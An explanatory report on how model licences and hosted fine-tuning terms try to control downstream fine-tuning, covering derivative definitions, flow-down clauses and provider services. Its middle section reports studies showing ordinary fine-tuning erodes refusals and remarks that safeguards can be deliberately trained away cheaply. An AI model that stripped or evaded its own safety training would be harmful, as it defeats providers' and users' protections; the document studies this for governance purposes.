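# Licence and terms-of-use clauses as a control on the fine-tuning of AI models

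## Fine-tuning and the agreements that govern it

Many companies that build AI models let other people train those models further, under conditions set out in a licence or terms of service. Most of these agreements prohibit certain uses of the altered model, and some require particular safety measures. Once a provider (the company or group that built the model and sets the terms) has handed a model over, it has few other means of control. These clauses rest on two assumptions that are open to doubt: that a court would uphold them, and that somebody can check compliance without reading data that customers have good reason to keep private.

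### Weights, and two ways to change them

In practice, a language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The developer supplies examples, usually pairs of a request and the answer the model ought to give, and the training procedure gradually adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable.

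Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. A method that needs less computing power keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of new ones, called an adapter, whose effect the model adds to that of the originals. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form, the adapter is a pair of thin matrices. For a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter has one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096. That makes 131,072 numbers to train, less than 1% of the original. Multiplying the two matrices gives a correction the same size as the block. The adapter is a small file that its maker can distribute without the original model, which makes it harder for licence drafters to define a derivative model (a model that a licence treats as made from the original).

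A downstream developer is anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another party's model. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whatever its licence says about use. The developer can train such a model on any suitable machine, and the provider does not see the training. The alternative is hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads training data and the operator of the service runs the training on its own machines.

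Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes one such service. The customer prepares a file of example conversations, uploads it, picks a model and waits for minutes or hours. When the job finishes, the customer deploys the new version and sends it requests over the internet. The service accepts as few as 10 examples, though Microsoft recommends starting with 50 good ones. It offers closed OpenAI models as well as open-weight ones such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so a customer may have to satisfy both the model's licence and the service's terms. Providers can also stop offering fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, even active customers of its self-serve service will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

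Suppose a provider releases a chat model with open weights, and a health-software firm fine-tunes it on patient messages so that it can draft replies. The firm puts its version online, and a third party unknown to the provider downloads it and builds something else with it. If the firm had fine-tuned a closed model on a hosted service instead, it would have had no weights for the third party to download, but the operator of the service would have the patients' messages.

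### Which documents bind

The firm may find several documents attached to the model, and it does not owe obedience to all of them.

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) describes a licence as a contractual agreement in which the owner of some intellectual property allows another party to use it, subject to restrictions on place, time, behaviour or onward transfer. A licensee who breaks those restrictions may face claims for breach of contract and for infringement of the owner's rights. Downloadable weights normally come with a licence, while hosted fine-tuning is usually governed by terms of service, which customers accept in order to use the service. Both are meant to be legally binding, but few courts have ruled on how far they bind users of AI models.

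An acceptable use policy is a list of prohibited uses and is not binding on its own. Klyman explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that developers make it binding by including it in their licence or terms of service. A model card accompanies a model and describes its intended uses and the uses its makers consider out of scope. Klyman points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences do not generally refer to them.

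If the model card lists medical use as out of scope but the licence does not mention it, the health-software firm breaks no promise by going ahead. The firm is in breach from the first day if the same words are in an acceptable use policy that the licence incorporates. It could easily face such a policy, since 8 of the 30 developers' policies that Klyman compared in 2024 prohibited use of the models in highly regulated fields such as legal, medical and financial advice. A firm in such a field might still negotiate a private contract on easier terms, and outsiders would not know.

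### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safeguards

Providers train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, and they often base those refusals on their own acceptable use policies. Klyman notes that the risks Meta set out to reduce in training Llama 2 correspond closely to the prohibited uses in that model's licence. Refusals are therefore the first means of enforcing the contract, and they work without anyone having to detect a breach. Providers also rely on them in public argument. According to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), OpenAI has maintained that models like GPT-3.5 are not high-risk when the provider excludes high-risk uses in its guidelines and takes reasonable measures against misuse. That position is much harder to defend if customers can accidentally erode those measures through fine-tuning.

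In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on popular datasets not designed to do harm. To measure the effect, they wrote a test of 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories taken from the prohibited uses in OpenAI's and Meta's own policies. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so it roughly measures how often the model gives real help with something its provider's terms forbid.

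One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. With Dolly, a similar dataset, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively. The starting points differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. The Llama runs used the officially recommended settings, and more aggressive settings generally did more damage. The damage also varied by category, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories in both models.

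These figures are now historical, as OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions. Newer models show the same effect. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on 288 harmful requests each. In 84 of the 138, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the requests before fine-tuning. After adapter training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, Dolly or a similar coding dataset, it complied with between 34% and 59%, and after full fine-tuning on the same datasets, with between 53.5% and 84.4%. The largest model had 32 billion weights, so the experiment does not show what happens to the biggest models of late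 2026. Every run fitted on a single graphics processor, so the results do cover models that a small company could afford to alter.

Fine-tuning on medical exam questions left refusals nearly intact in every model. School mathematics problems did the same except in OLMo-2-13B, where they raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training on the same data with a different random seed, the result changed by a median of 5 points and in one case by 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarises an earlier study that attributed the most harmful effects to examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats, which is hard to reconcile with the mostly harmless mathematics problems. For now, it seems unwise to predict from the look of a dataset how it will affect a model's refusals, so someone has to test the fine-tuned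 model.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise a model's rate of unsafe answers on a standard set of harmful prompts from almost zero to 85.7%, while its accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A developer may not think to check safety after fine-tuning, and one that checked only whether the model still did its job would notice little change. Adapters reduced the damage when there was little training data, but this protection faded as the amount of data grew.

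Both groups also looked inside the models and broadly agree on what goes wrong. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using each original model's internal states, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. When applied to the states at the end of the user's request, the classifier worked as well as before, even in versions that complied with most of the harmful requests. The fine-tuned models therefore still hold the information that a request is harmful, but refuse less often. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to require a repair, as is Guo and colleagues' success in restoring refusals with a few safety examples.

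For the health-software firm, the cleanest medical comparison is in *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark that scores models over several turns of conversation, because it compares medical models with the models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

Other results vary widely. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, put 1,100 high-risk medical queries to 15 models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, a related medical model called UltraMedical to 61.2%, and another medical version to only 4.8%. These are finished products whose makers used different data and methods, so the gap cannot be attributed to medical training alone. Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*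 (2026) reports a consistent safety improvement for UltraMedical and declines for three other medical model families. The tests cover different situations and perhaps different versions of the model, so both findings may be right. A firm free to choose its own safety test could therefore, with some luck, find one that gives the result it wants.

Patient messages are also riskier material than exam questions. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model grade 100,000 medical question-and-answer pairs from a widely available collection, and only 27.68% received one of the two safest of five grades. The risks they consider include overconfident diagnosis and unlicensed medical practice. A brisk instruction that is proper from a physician may be neither safe nor lawful from software that has learned to imitate one,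 so the original replies were not necessarily reckless. The firm's data could likewise be well meant and still train its model to give unsafe answers.

All of this concerns safeguards lost by accident. People who want to remove them can remove most of them by fine-tuning, at very little cost and by either route.

### From forbidden uses to required safeguards

The idea of writing responsible behaviour into a licence is older than these experiments. Contractor and colleagues first circulated their proposal in 2020. They objected that companies had published many ethical guidelines for AI that outsiders could not enforce. A developer worried about misuse could withhold a model, as OpenAI at first did with the full version of GPT-2, but many developers wanted to share their work. Software licences already limited users to internal use or to certain countries. Contractor and colleagues argued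 that a licence could also forbid particular uses of a model, such as large-scale surveillance.

A term of this kind is called a behavioural-use clause, the defining feature of the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). Most of the proposal's authors belonged to the RAIL initiative. For the clause to apply to the third party in the health example, the licence also needs a flow-down clause, which requires each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next. Contractor and colleagues acknowledged that the model's owner has to detect violations and be prepared to go to court or arbitration over them.

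A behavioural-use clause governs what people do with a model. The fine-tuning results expose a gap in this approach, because a model can lose a safeguard without anyone breaking a term. The health-software firm can avoid every prohibited use, train on its own lawfully held data and pass all the restrictions on to the third party, but it may still hand over a model that helps with fraud when the original would have refused.

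Qi and colleagues proposed to close the gap by tying responsible-AI licences "to actual technical interventions at fine-tuning time", for example safety checks before release or a prescribed method of training. A safety condition is a term that makes permission to fine-tune a model, or to release the result, depend on a stated safety measure. They give the proposal one paragraph near the end of a long technical paper, offer no draft wording, and admit that monitoring and enforcement can be difficult. On a hosted service, the operator runs the training and can build the measure in. When a firm downloads the weights, the provider has only the firm's promise to apply the measure and must check from a distance whether it did.

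## Choosing between a weights licence, a hosted service and no fine-tuning

Before drafting any clause, a provider decides whether to give customers the weights, access to a training service, or neither. That decision determines much of its later influence over fine-tuning. Six arrangements cover most of the choices. For hosted fine-tuning, the table assumes that the provider runs its own service.

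| Arrangement | What the provider can see | What it can stop | Can it withdraw access? | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive weights licence | Only what the customer publishes | Almost nothing | No, though it can change the terms of later releases | Very little |
| Restricted weights licence | Only what the customer publishes | Nothing directly; it can threaten to sue over a prohibited use | On paper; existing copies still work | Some uses, and the freedom to pass the model on without conditions |
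| Weights released on application | Who applied and for what stated purpose, then nothing | The first download, by refusing the applicant | It can refuse later downloads but not recall earlier ones | Time and anonymity, and perhaps access |
| Hosted fine-tuning under service terms | Training data, training jobs and later requests | A training job, a deployment or a whole account | Yes, unless the customer has downloaded the weights | Sole possession of its data, and any say in how long the model lasts |
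| Negotiated contract | Whatever the two sides agree | Whatever the two sides agree | On the agreed terms | Time, legal fees and some bargaining power |
| No fine-tuning | Ordinary requests and answers | All fine-tuning of that model, as long as the weights stay secret | Yes, to the ordinary service | Any behaviour that instructions alone cannot produce |

The most important difference in the table is whether the customer gets a copy of the weights. Once the health-software firm has a copy, the provider cannot make it stop working. If the provider terminates the licence, the firm's software can keep drafting replies to patients while the two sides dispute the termination. On a hosted service, the provider can suspend the account the same day, and it is then up to the firm to contest the suspension.

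A permissive licence, such as the MIT License or Apache License 2.0, allows almost any use as long as people keep the required notices. A provider that chooses one gives up a legal claim it might have struggled to enforce, but its customers have fewer terms to follow. A restricted licence lets the provider keep that claim. It may also influence careful companies that would comply without being sued, and this is probably its main practical effect.

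An application form gives the provider a name and a stated purpose, so it knows whom to contact. The form does little to prevent copying, since one approved applicant can send the model file to anybody. Providers also sometimes drop the application requirement. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, customers had to request access to AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, until 17 November 2026. Any Google Cloud project can now deploy it.

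The company that hosts a model often didn't develop it. If the firm fine-tunes Meta's Llama on Amazon's machines, Amazon holds the patient messages and can switch the model off, while Meta can rely only on its licence. Hosting therefore gives the model's developer more control only if the developer is also the host.

Refusing all fine-tuning gives a provider the most control over its own model. It does much less to limit what customers can do, because they can fine-tune somebody else's open-weight model on the same training data.

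### How common restricted licences are

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. It reported behavioural-use licences on 12.1% of them and open-source licences on 61.5%.

These percentages must be shares of the licensed models, not of all 1.7 million, because 61.5% of 1.7 million is about 1.05 million and fewer than 650,000 models had any licence. That makes roughly 79,000 models with behavioural-use licences, 400,000 with open-source ones and 170,000 with other kinds. More than a million models had no licence. Behavioural-use licences therefore covered about 4.6% of all models on the site.

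McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing. They cite their earlier study, in which the share of models with such licences rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. Unless the two studies counted differently, however, the share has since fallen by more than a third, though the number of restricted models may have kept growing.

Some of the demand comes from small developers. McDuff and colleagues ran a free website that assembles a licence from a menu of clauses, and people used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. The most popular type allowed research use only.

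A count of this kind gives an abandoned student project the same weight as Llama, so the terms of widely used model families matter more. In May 2025, Llama, Google's Gemma, DeepSeek-V3 and Falcon came with behavioural restrictions. Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite, Microsoft's Phi and the Mistral models had open-source licences without such restrictions. Microsoft's guidance asked Phi's users to think carefully about high-risk uses, but the licence did not require this.

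Some developers have changed their licence terms, and not all in the same direction. DeepSeek restricted the uses of V3 and then released R1 under the MIT License. The image generator Stable Diffusion started with behavioural restrictions, switched to an open-source licence and later returned to restrictions. McDuff and colleagues take this as a sign that developers care about misuse but are unsure about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court. That seems reasonable, though competition for users could also explain the changes.

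Restrictions can also hinder other people's releases. The Dolma training dataset first had a licence with behavioural restrictions. Its switch to a licence without them made it possible to release the OLMo models, which were trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. Because licences change, the health-software firm has to read the licence of the exact version it downloads rather than rely on the model family's reputation.

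### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. It reported that by April 2024 thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on the service.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, as set out on its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it shut out those that had not sent a request to a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers have until 6 January 2027.

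Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. On 14 October, OpenAI gave notice that GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide names only two other models that customers could fine-tune, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, and OpenAI had already set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both. A customer who trains a model at the last opportunity will be able to use it for little more than a week.

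The October notice gave customers three months. OpenAI's usual minimum notice is six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Three months is not long for a firm that must choose a new model, fine-tune it elsewhere and retest it before patients see its replies. Customers can also ask OpenAI's sales team about dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which it can provide in some cases. A large customer may therefore be able to negotiate an extension that a small one cannot.

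OpenAI attributed the closure of self-serve fine-tuning to falling demand. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones. "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster," OpenAI wrote, so it was seeing fewer cases that needed fine-tuning. In the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one customer guessed that the company wanted to save money.

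OpenAI did not cite safety as a motive in its notices about the closure, though one might suspect it because fine-tuning so easily erodes refusals. The reason OpenAI did give is plausible by itself. In a post that Sawers quotes, Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize similarly said that a small group of companies does more training than ever, while everyone else adjusts the prompts and tools around the model.

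Whatever the motive, closing the self-serve fine-tuning platform gives OpenAI more control over its closed models. From January, customers will no longer be able to use it to train away a model's refusals, on purpose or by accident. But Microsoft still sells fine-tuning of several of the closed models, and anyone with suitable hardware can train OpenAI's open-weight models.

### What Microsoft, Google and Amazon still sell

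Microsoft's service is the closest comparison, because it covers some of the same models on a different timetable. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, gave 31 March 2027 as the date when fine-tuned versions of those two models stop running. On OpenAI's own service they stop eleven weeks earlier, so two customers who fine-tune the same model on the same data could lose it at different times, depending on the host. For the GPT-4.1 family, Microsoft planned to let customers run their fine-tuned versions for a year after training ends.

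Microsoft's open-weight choices include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Its most capable offering from OpenAI is reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5. In this method the model answers a set of prompts, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Microsoft made this offering generally available in May 2026, but only to customers it invites.

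Google is still extending its hosted fine-tuning service. On 20 November 2026, Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had already released Gemini 4 models by then, and its announcements list many features but don't mention fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a separate service for open-weight models such as Llama 3.1.

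Customers of a continuing service can still face the shutdown of their fine-tuned model with no replacement to move to. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer reported running a product on fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had scheduled to shut down on 17 June 2026. At the time of the post, Google did not offer fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model.

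Amazon Bedrock offers few closed models from other companies for fine-tuning. *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own models, several versions of Llama 3 and, from Anthropic, only Claude 3 Haiku, in a version from March 2024. Since February 2026, according to an AWS announcement, customers have also been able to apply reinforcement fine-tuning to open-weight models. *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B.

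Across the three services, the closed models that every customer can fine-tune are mostly older or smaller than the companies' best. A customer who insists on fine-tuning will therefore often be comparing a closed model of modest ability with an open-weight one, and the hosted services sell both. A provider might hold back its newest models for safety, because training and storing thousands of custom versions of a very large model is expensive, or because few customers ask to fine-tune them. The lists of available models do not show which reason applies.

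### Tinker, a hosted service that hands over the weights

Tinker, the fine-tuning service of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, does not fit neatly into one row of the table. Under the company's *Service Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026, customers train on machines the company provides. While they do, the company has a host's usual powers to review their data and activity and to suspend them immediately for breaking its acceptable use policy.

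For certain open-weight models, the company may also let customers download their fine-tuned weights and run them on their own machines. Once the download finishes, the company has no technical control over that copy, and suspending the customer does not affect it.

Its contractual control also weakens. The acceptable use policy covers use of the service and of "Customer Content", which the terms define as prompts, outputs and training datasets. This definition does not include weights, which the clause on exporting data mentions separately. The terms allow customers to use a downloaded model for lawful purposes, subject to the rest of the agreement, so a lawyer could dispute how much of the policy still applies.

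The original model's licence applies in any case. Thinking Machines Lab requires customers to obey it but is not a party to it and disclaims responsibility for it. If the health-software firm fine-tuned another company's restricted model on Tinker and downloaded the result, the restrictions on that result would come mainly from that model's provider, which would not have seen any of the training.

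Thinking Machines Lab does not let customers download the weights of any model it owns unless it expressly agrees in writing. It is more permissive with weights that anyone can already download. This difference makes commercial sense, because another download of a public model adds little risk beyond what its release already created.

The termination terms give customers another reason to download a copy of their model. Either side may end the agreement at any time by written notice. The company will then normally try to keep the customer's data and weights available for 30 days, unless it ended the agreement because the customer broke the terms. A prudent customer will therefore download its model as soon as training finishes, which also takes that copy out of the host's control.

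The health-software firm has a more basic problem with Tinker, whose acceptable use policy forbids customers to upload health information. The firm would break the terms with its first batch of patient messages. A negotiated contract might solve this, because an enterprise agreement with Thinking Machines Lab overrides the standard terms wherever the two conflict. Without such an agreement, the firm could use a host that accepts medical data or download an open-weight model and train it in its own building.

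The last option best protects the patients' privacy, since no outside company receives their messages, but it also lets the provider see the least. Customers with the most sensitive data have the strongest reasons to choose it, and their models may most need checking.

### Vetting customers

Some providers make access depend on who the customer is. Usually, an organisation applies and explains what it wants to do, and the provider approves or refuses the application. Access is tied to the approved account, which the provider can cancel if the customer turns out to have lied.

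GPT-5 on Microsoft's service is the clearest current case of selective access to fine-tuning. Microsoft tells customers who want reinforcement fine-tuning to contact their account team and wait for an invitation, which lets it choose who may alter a fairly capable closed model. But Microsoft may simply invite the customers who spend the most, so the process is weak evidence of vetting for safety.

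Vetting has a clearer safety purpose in cybersecurity, although the examples there concern using a model, not fine-tuning it. A request to find a weakness in software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or a criminal, so the provider learns more from the customer's identity than from the text. On 23 November 2026 Google Cloud made a cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Neon generally available, but only for defensive work that it has approved through its Fairwind Program. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which Google Cloud offers in preview, lets verified organisations use certain Claude models for defensive work without the default restrictions on requests that could serve either attack or defence.

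Programmes that offer less restricted models to verified users remove one honest reason for fine-tuning. A security company whose model keeps refusing legitimate work could download an open-weight model and train the refusals out of it without anyone else knowing. It may not bother if it can prove who it is and use a provider's less restricted model instead. The provider keeps the weights of that model and can end the company's access.

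Vetting favours established companies with an account manager over students and two-person start-ups, who may have equally good intentions but no way to prove them. It also covers only the organisation that applies. Suppose the provider in the health example had released its weights on application and approved the firm. A third party who later downloads the firm's version would not have to apply to the provider, and whether anyone checks that party depends on what the firm has agreed to do.

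Hosted services have a version of the same problem, because an approved customer may serve thousands of people the host has never approved. Google Cloud partly addressed this on 11 November 2026, when it began letting companies that build products on Gemini attach an anonymous identifier for each user to their requests. If one user breaks the rules, Google can trace the violation to that user and is less likely to act against the customer's entire project.

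## Writing terms that carry over to fine-tuned versions

If the provider in the health example chooses a restricted weights licence, the firm accepts the terms when it downloads the model. The provider also wants the terms to apply to the firm's fine-tuned version and to the third party who downloads that version. The licence therefore needs a flow-down clause, which binds each recipient in turn, and a definition of the altered models it covers.

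Existing licences carry their terms over to fine-tuned versions in quite different ways. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, dated its Open RAIL-M licence (OpenRAIL-M) 18 August 2022. It adapted the licence from a similar one for its own language model, BLOOM, so that anyone could apply it to other models. The latest licence in Meta's Llama series, the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), took effect on 5 April 2025.

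Meta has since written another licence, the Muse Model License, for Muse Spark Open, a much larger model released on 15 October 2026. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" and invites developers to fine-tune the model. Two months earlier, Meta had released the smaller Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026).

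### What counts as a derivative model

Licences extend their terms to derivatives because, if they restricted only "the model", a firm could fine-tune it and argue that it was now running a different one. The licence's definition of "derivative" determines which models the terms cover.

The Llama 4 licence uses the copyright term "derivative works" without defining it. In copyright law, a derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation of a novel. It is unclear how well the term fits a model's weights, which are a file of trained numbers, and it may not fit at all if copyright does not protect them. The licence also covers "any portion" of the original Llama Materials, which helps the licensor if somebody copies only part of the weights.

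That phrase hardly covers adapters. LoRA training usually starts with random numbers in one of the adapter's two matrices and zeros in the other. Training changes only these numbers, so the finished adapter file contains no portion of the original model, although the adapter is useless without that model.

OpenRAIL-M's much fuller definition covers all modifications to the model, works based on it, and any other model created by "transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output". An adapter is fairly clearly a work based on the model. The transfer wording also covers distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, even if the two share no weights.

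The transfer has to take place "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly to the Model". Some limit of this kind is sensible, because otherwise a model trained on web pages might count as a derivative of every chatbot whose text appeared on them. But this wording makes the definition depend on the developer's purpose. Someone who used a chat model's answers to teach a small model to sort messages by urgency could argue that the small model was never meant to perform like the original.

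Merging can mean adding an adapter's correction to the original weights to make one full-size file, or combining two complete models, for instance by averaging their weights. Both operations produce a file based on the original, so OpenRAIL-M covers it and the Llama licence probably does too.

Anyone who has both the original model and the merged file can subtract the original from the merged version, recover the correction and distribute it separately as an adapter. A licence that covered merged models but not adapters would therefore be easy to get around.

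A drafter can avoid most of these disputes by listing what counts as a derivative: fine-tuned versions, adapters distributed with or without the original model, merges that use any of its weights, and models trained on its outputs. A provider could instead state that models trained on outputs are not derivatives, and then either restrict such training in a separate clause or allow it.

### Prohibited uses

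OpenRAIL-M lists 13 restrictions in an attachment and applies them to both the original model and its derivatives. The restrictions differ in what a provider would have to prove. The ban on false information applies only when someone spreads it "with the purpose of harming others", so the provider needs evidence of intent. One of the bans on discrimination also covers uses that have a discriminatory effect, whatever the user intended. The medical ban depends only on the subject and prohibits any use of the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation".

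A ban by subject is easier to check, but it forbids good uses along with bad ones. The health-software firm would break it by drafting medical advice even if a doctor corrected and approved every reply. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) includes a narrower version in its summary of existing clauses, which allows an unaccredited system to give medical advice if medical professionals oversee the use. A smaller flaw is that the OpenRAIL-M wording joins giving advice and interpreting results with "and", so a firm that only gave advice could argue that the ban applies only to doing both. That argument would probably fail, but using "or" would have prevented it.

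OpenRAIL-M also forbids any use that breaks an applicable law. This saves the drafter from listing every crime, but it also requires users to obey laws that the provider may dislike. In a country that punishes criticism of the government, a journalist who used the model to write such criticism could breach the licence.

It also matters whether the list is in the licence itself or in a separate policy. The Llama 4 licence incorporates a use policy on Meta's website, and Meta directs readers of that policy to the most recent copy. Meta could therefore update the policy to address new kinds of misuse, but the licence does not make clear whether a firm that downloaded the model in 2025 has to follow later changes. The OpenRAIL-M list is part of the licence, so everyone knows which version applies, but the provider cannot easily add to it for copies already in circulation. A licence that links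 to a policy should at least give the policy's date and explain which changes affect existing users.

Unclear prohibitions can also put people off harmless fine-tuning. In its FAQ, Meta explains that developers may fine-tune Llama for languages it doesn't officially support without breaking the use policy, as long as they follow the rest of the terms.

### Passing the restrictions on

According to The Turing Way's *Machine Learning Model Licenses*, a flow-down clause is meant to dissuade people from misusing derivatives. OpenRAIL-M requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in the agreement with the recipient. The distributor must also give notice of the restrictions and provide a copy of the licence. Beyond that, the distributor may choose its own terms for its version and may charge for it.

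OpenRAIL-M counts a hosted service as distribution, so if the firm kept its model on its own servers and let patients chat with it, the firm would have to require the patients to obey the restrictions too. If a provider defined distribution as handing over a file, its terms would not cover hosted services, which is how most people encounter models.

The Llama 4 licence requires less of the firm, which must provide a copy of the agreement but does not have to write the restrictions into a contract of its own. The licence treats anyone who uses the Llama Materials as having accepted the agreement.

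The Llama 4 licence also leaves a gap that the Llama 2 licence of 2023 did not. The Llama 2 licence required anyone who passed on the model or a derivative to give the recipient a copy of the licence. The Llama 4 licence requires a copy "with any such Llama Materials". A developer who published only an adapter could argue that the file contained no Llama Materials and so did not need a copy, though Meta probably did not intend this.

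Even when the terms are well written, each recipient depends on the previous one to pass them on. If the firm mistakenly labels its version Apache 2.0, the third party may never see the restrictions. Large hosts don't necessarily take responsibility for checking. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* links to the licences and use policies of models on the company's service and makes customers responsible for following them.

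### Names, company size and location

Under the Llama 4 licence, anyone who distributes a derivative or a product containing one must display "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to train a model and then distributes that model must give it a name beginning with "Llama". These rules advertise the provider and make derivatives easier to find on a site with millions of models.

Meta's naming rule in the Llama 3 licence covered models made with the Llama Materials. By Llama 3.2, in September 2024, it also covered models made with their outputs. A small model from another family must now have a name that begins with "Llama" if its developer trained it on Llama's outputs, even though it contains none of Llama's weights. If the other family's licence also required its own name to come first, the developer could not comply with both.

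OpenRAIL-M gives no permission to use the provider's trademarks. It also requires developers who change files to add notices to them saying so. The notice requirement is arguably more useful for safety, because the next user can learn from the notices that the model may no longer behave like the original.

A naming rule is also easy to ignore. The Muse licence requires products to display "Built with Muse". Lambert (2026) notes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that almost nobody complied with Meta's similar requirement for Llama.

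Limits on company size mostly serve commercial purposes. The Llama 4 licence requires a company to ask Meta for permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. A company that passes 700 million later does not need permission. The limit carries over to derivatives, so a company over the limit would need Meta's permission to download the health firm's version, but not to use a finished product that contains it.

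Other providers have set different limits. According to Klyman, the licence for Alibaba's Qwen-VL restricted companies with over 100 million users, and the one for Falcon 180B forbade people to host the model as a service for other software. Lambert reports that under the Muse licence, companies making more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate licence to deploy the model. A large hospital group could pass that threshold without selling any AI.

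Regional limits protect the provider from local law. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* quotes the company's explanation for a similar earlier decision, "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

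This exclusion is in the use policy, but the licence grants "worldwide" rights, so a European firm that read only the licence would wrongly conclude that it had those rights. Even people who read both can be unsure. In *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, ptrdvn asked Meta whether the same clause in the Llama 3.3 policy applied to a text-only model, and Meta replied that the model was text-only. Fine-tuning and other changes make the question harder. If an American developer removed the image-handling parts of a Llama 4 model and published the rest, the clause would not make clear whether a European company could use the result.

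### Updates and termination

A duty to update is meant to get defective versions out of use. OpenRAIL-M requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". It also reserves the provider's right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model electronically.

These powers have little effect on downloaded weights, because the provider has no access to them. The duty to update also fits fine-tuned models badly. When the provider releases a new version, a developer has to fine-tune again and repeat its tests before switching, and the clause sets no deadline and does not define reasonable efforts. The new version might also come with a different licence. A more workable clause would apply only when the provider announced a specific defect, and would give developers a fixed period to repair or withdraw their versions. The provider would also need a way to contact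 developers, such as an address that each one has to supply. The Llama 4 licence does not require developers to update.

Termination clauses matter most when a user has already broken the terms. OpenRAIL-M grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence, subject to its conditions, and no clause ends that licence for misuse. The only express termination clause covers patent rights, which users lose if they bring certain patent lawsuits. A provider would therefore have to argue that the copyright permission never extended to someone who broke the conditions. That may be a good argument, but a short termination clause would have made it unnecessary.

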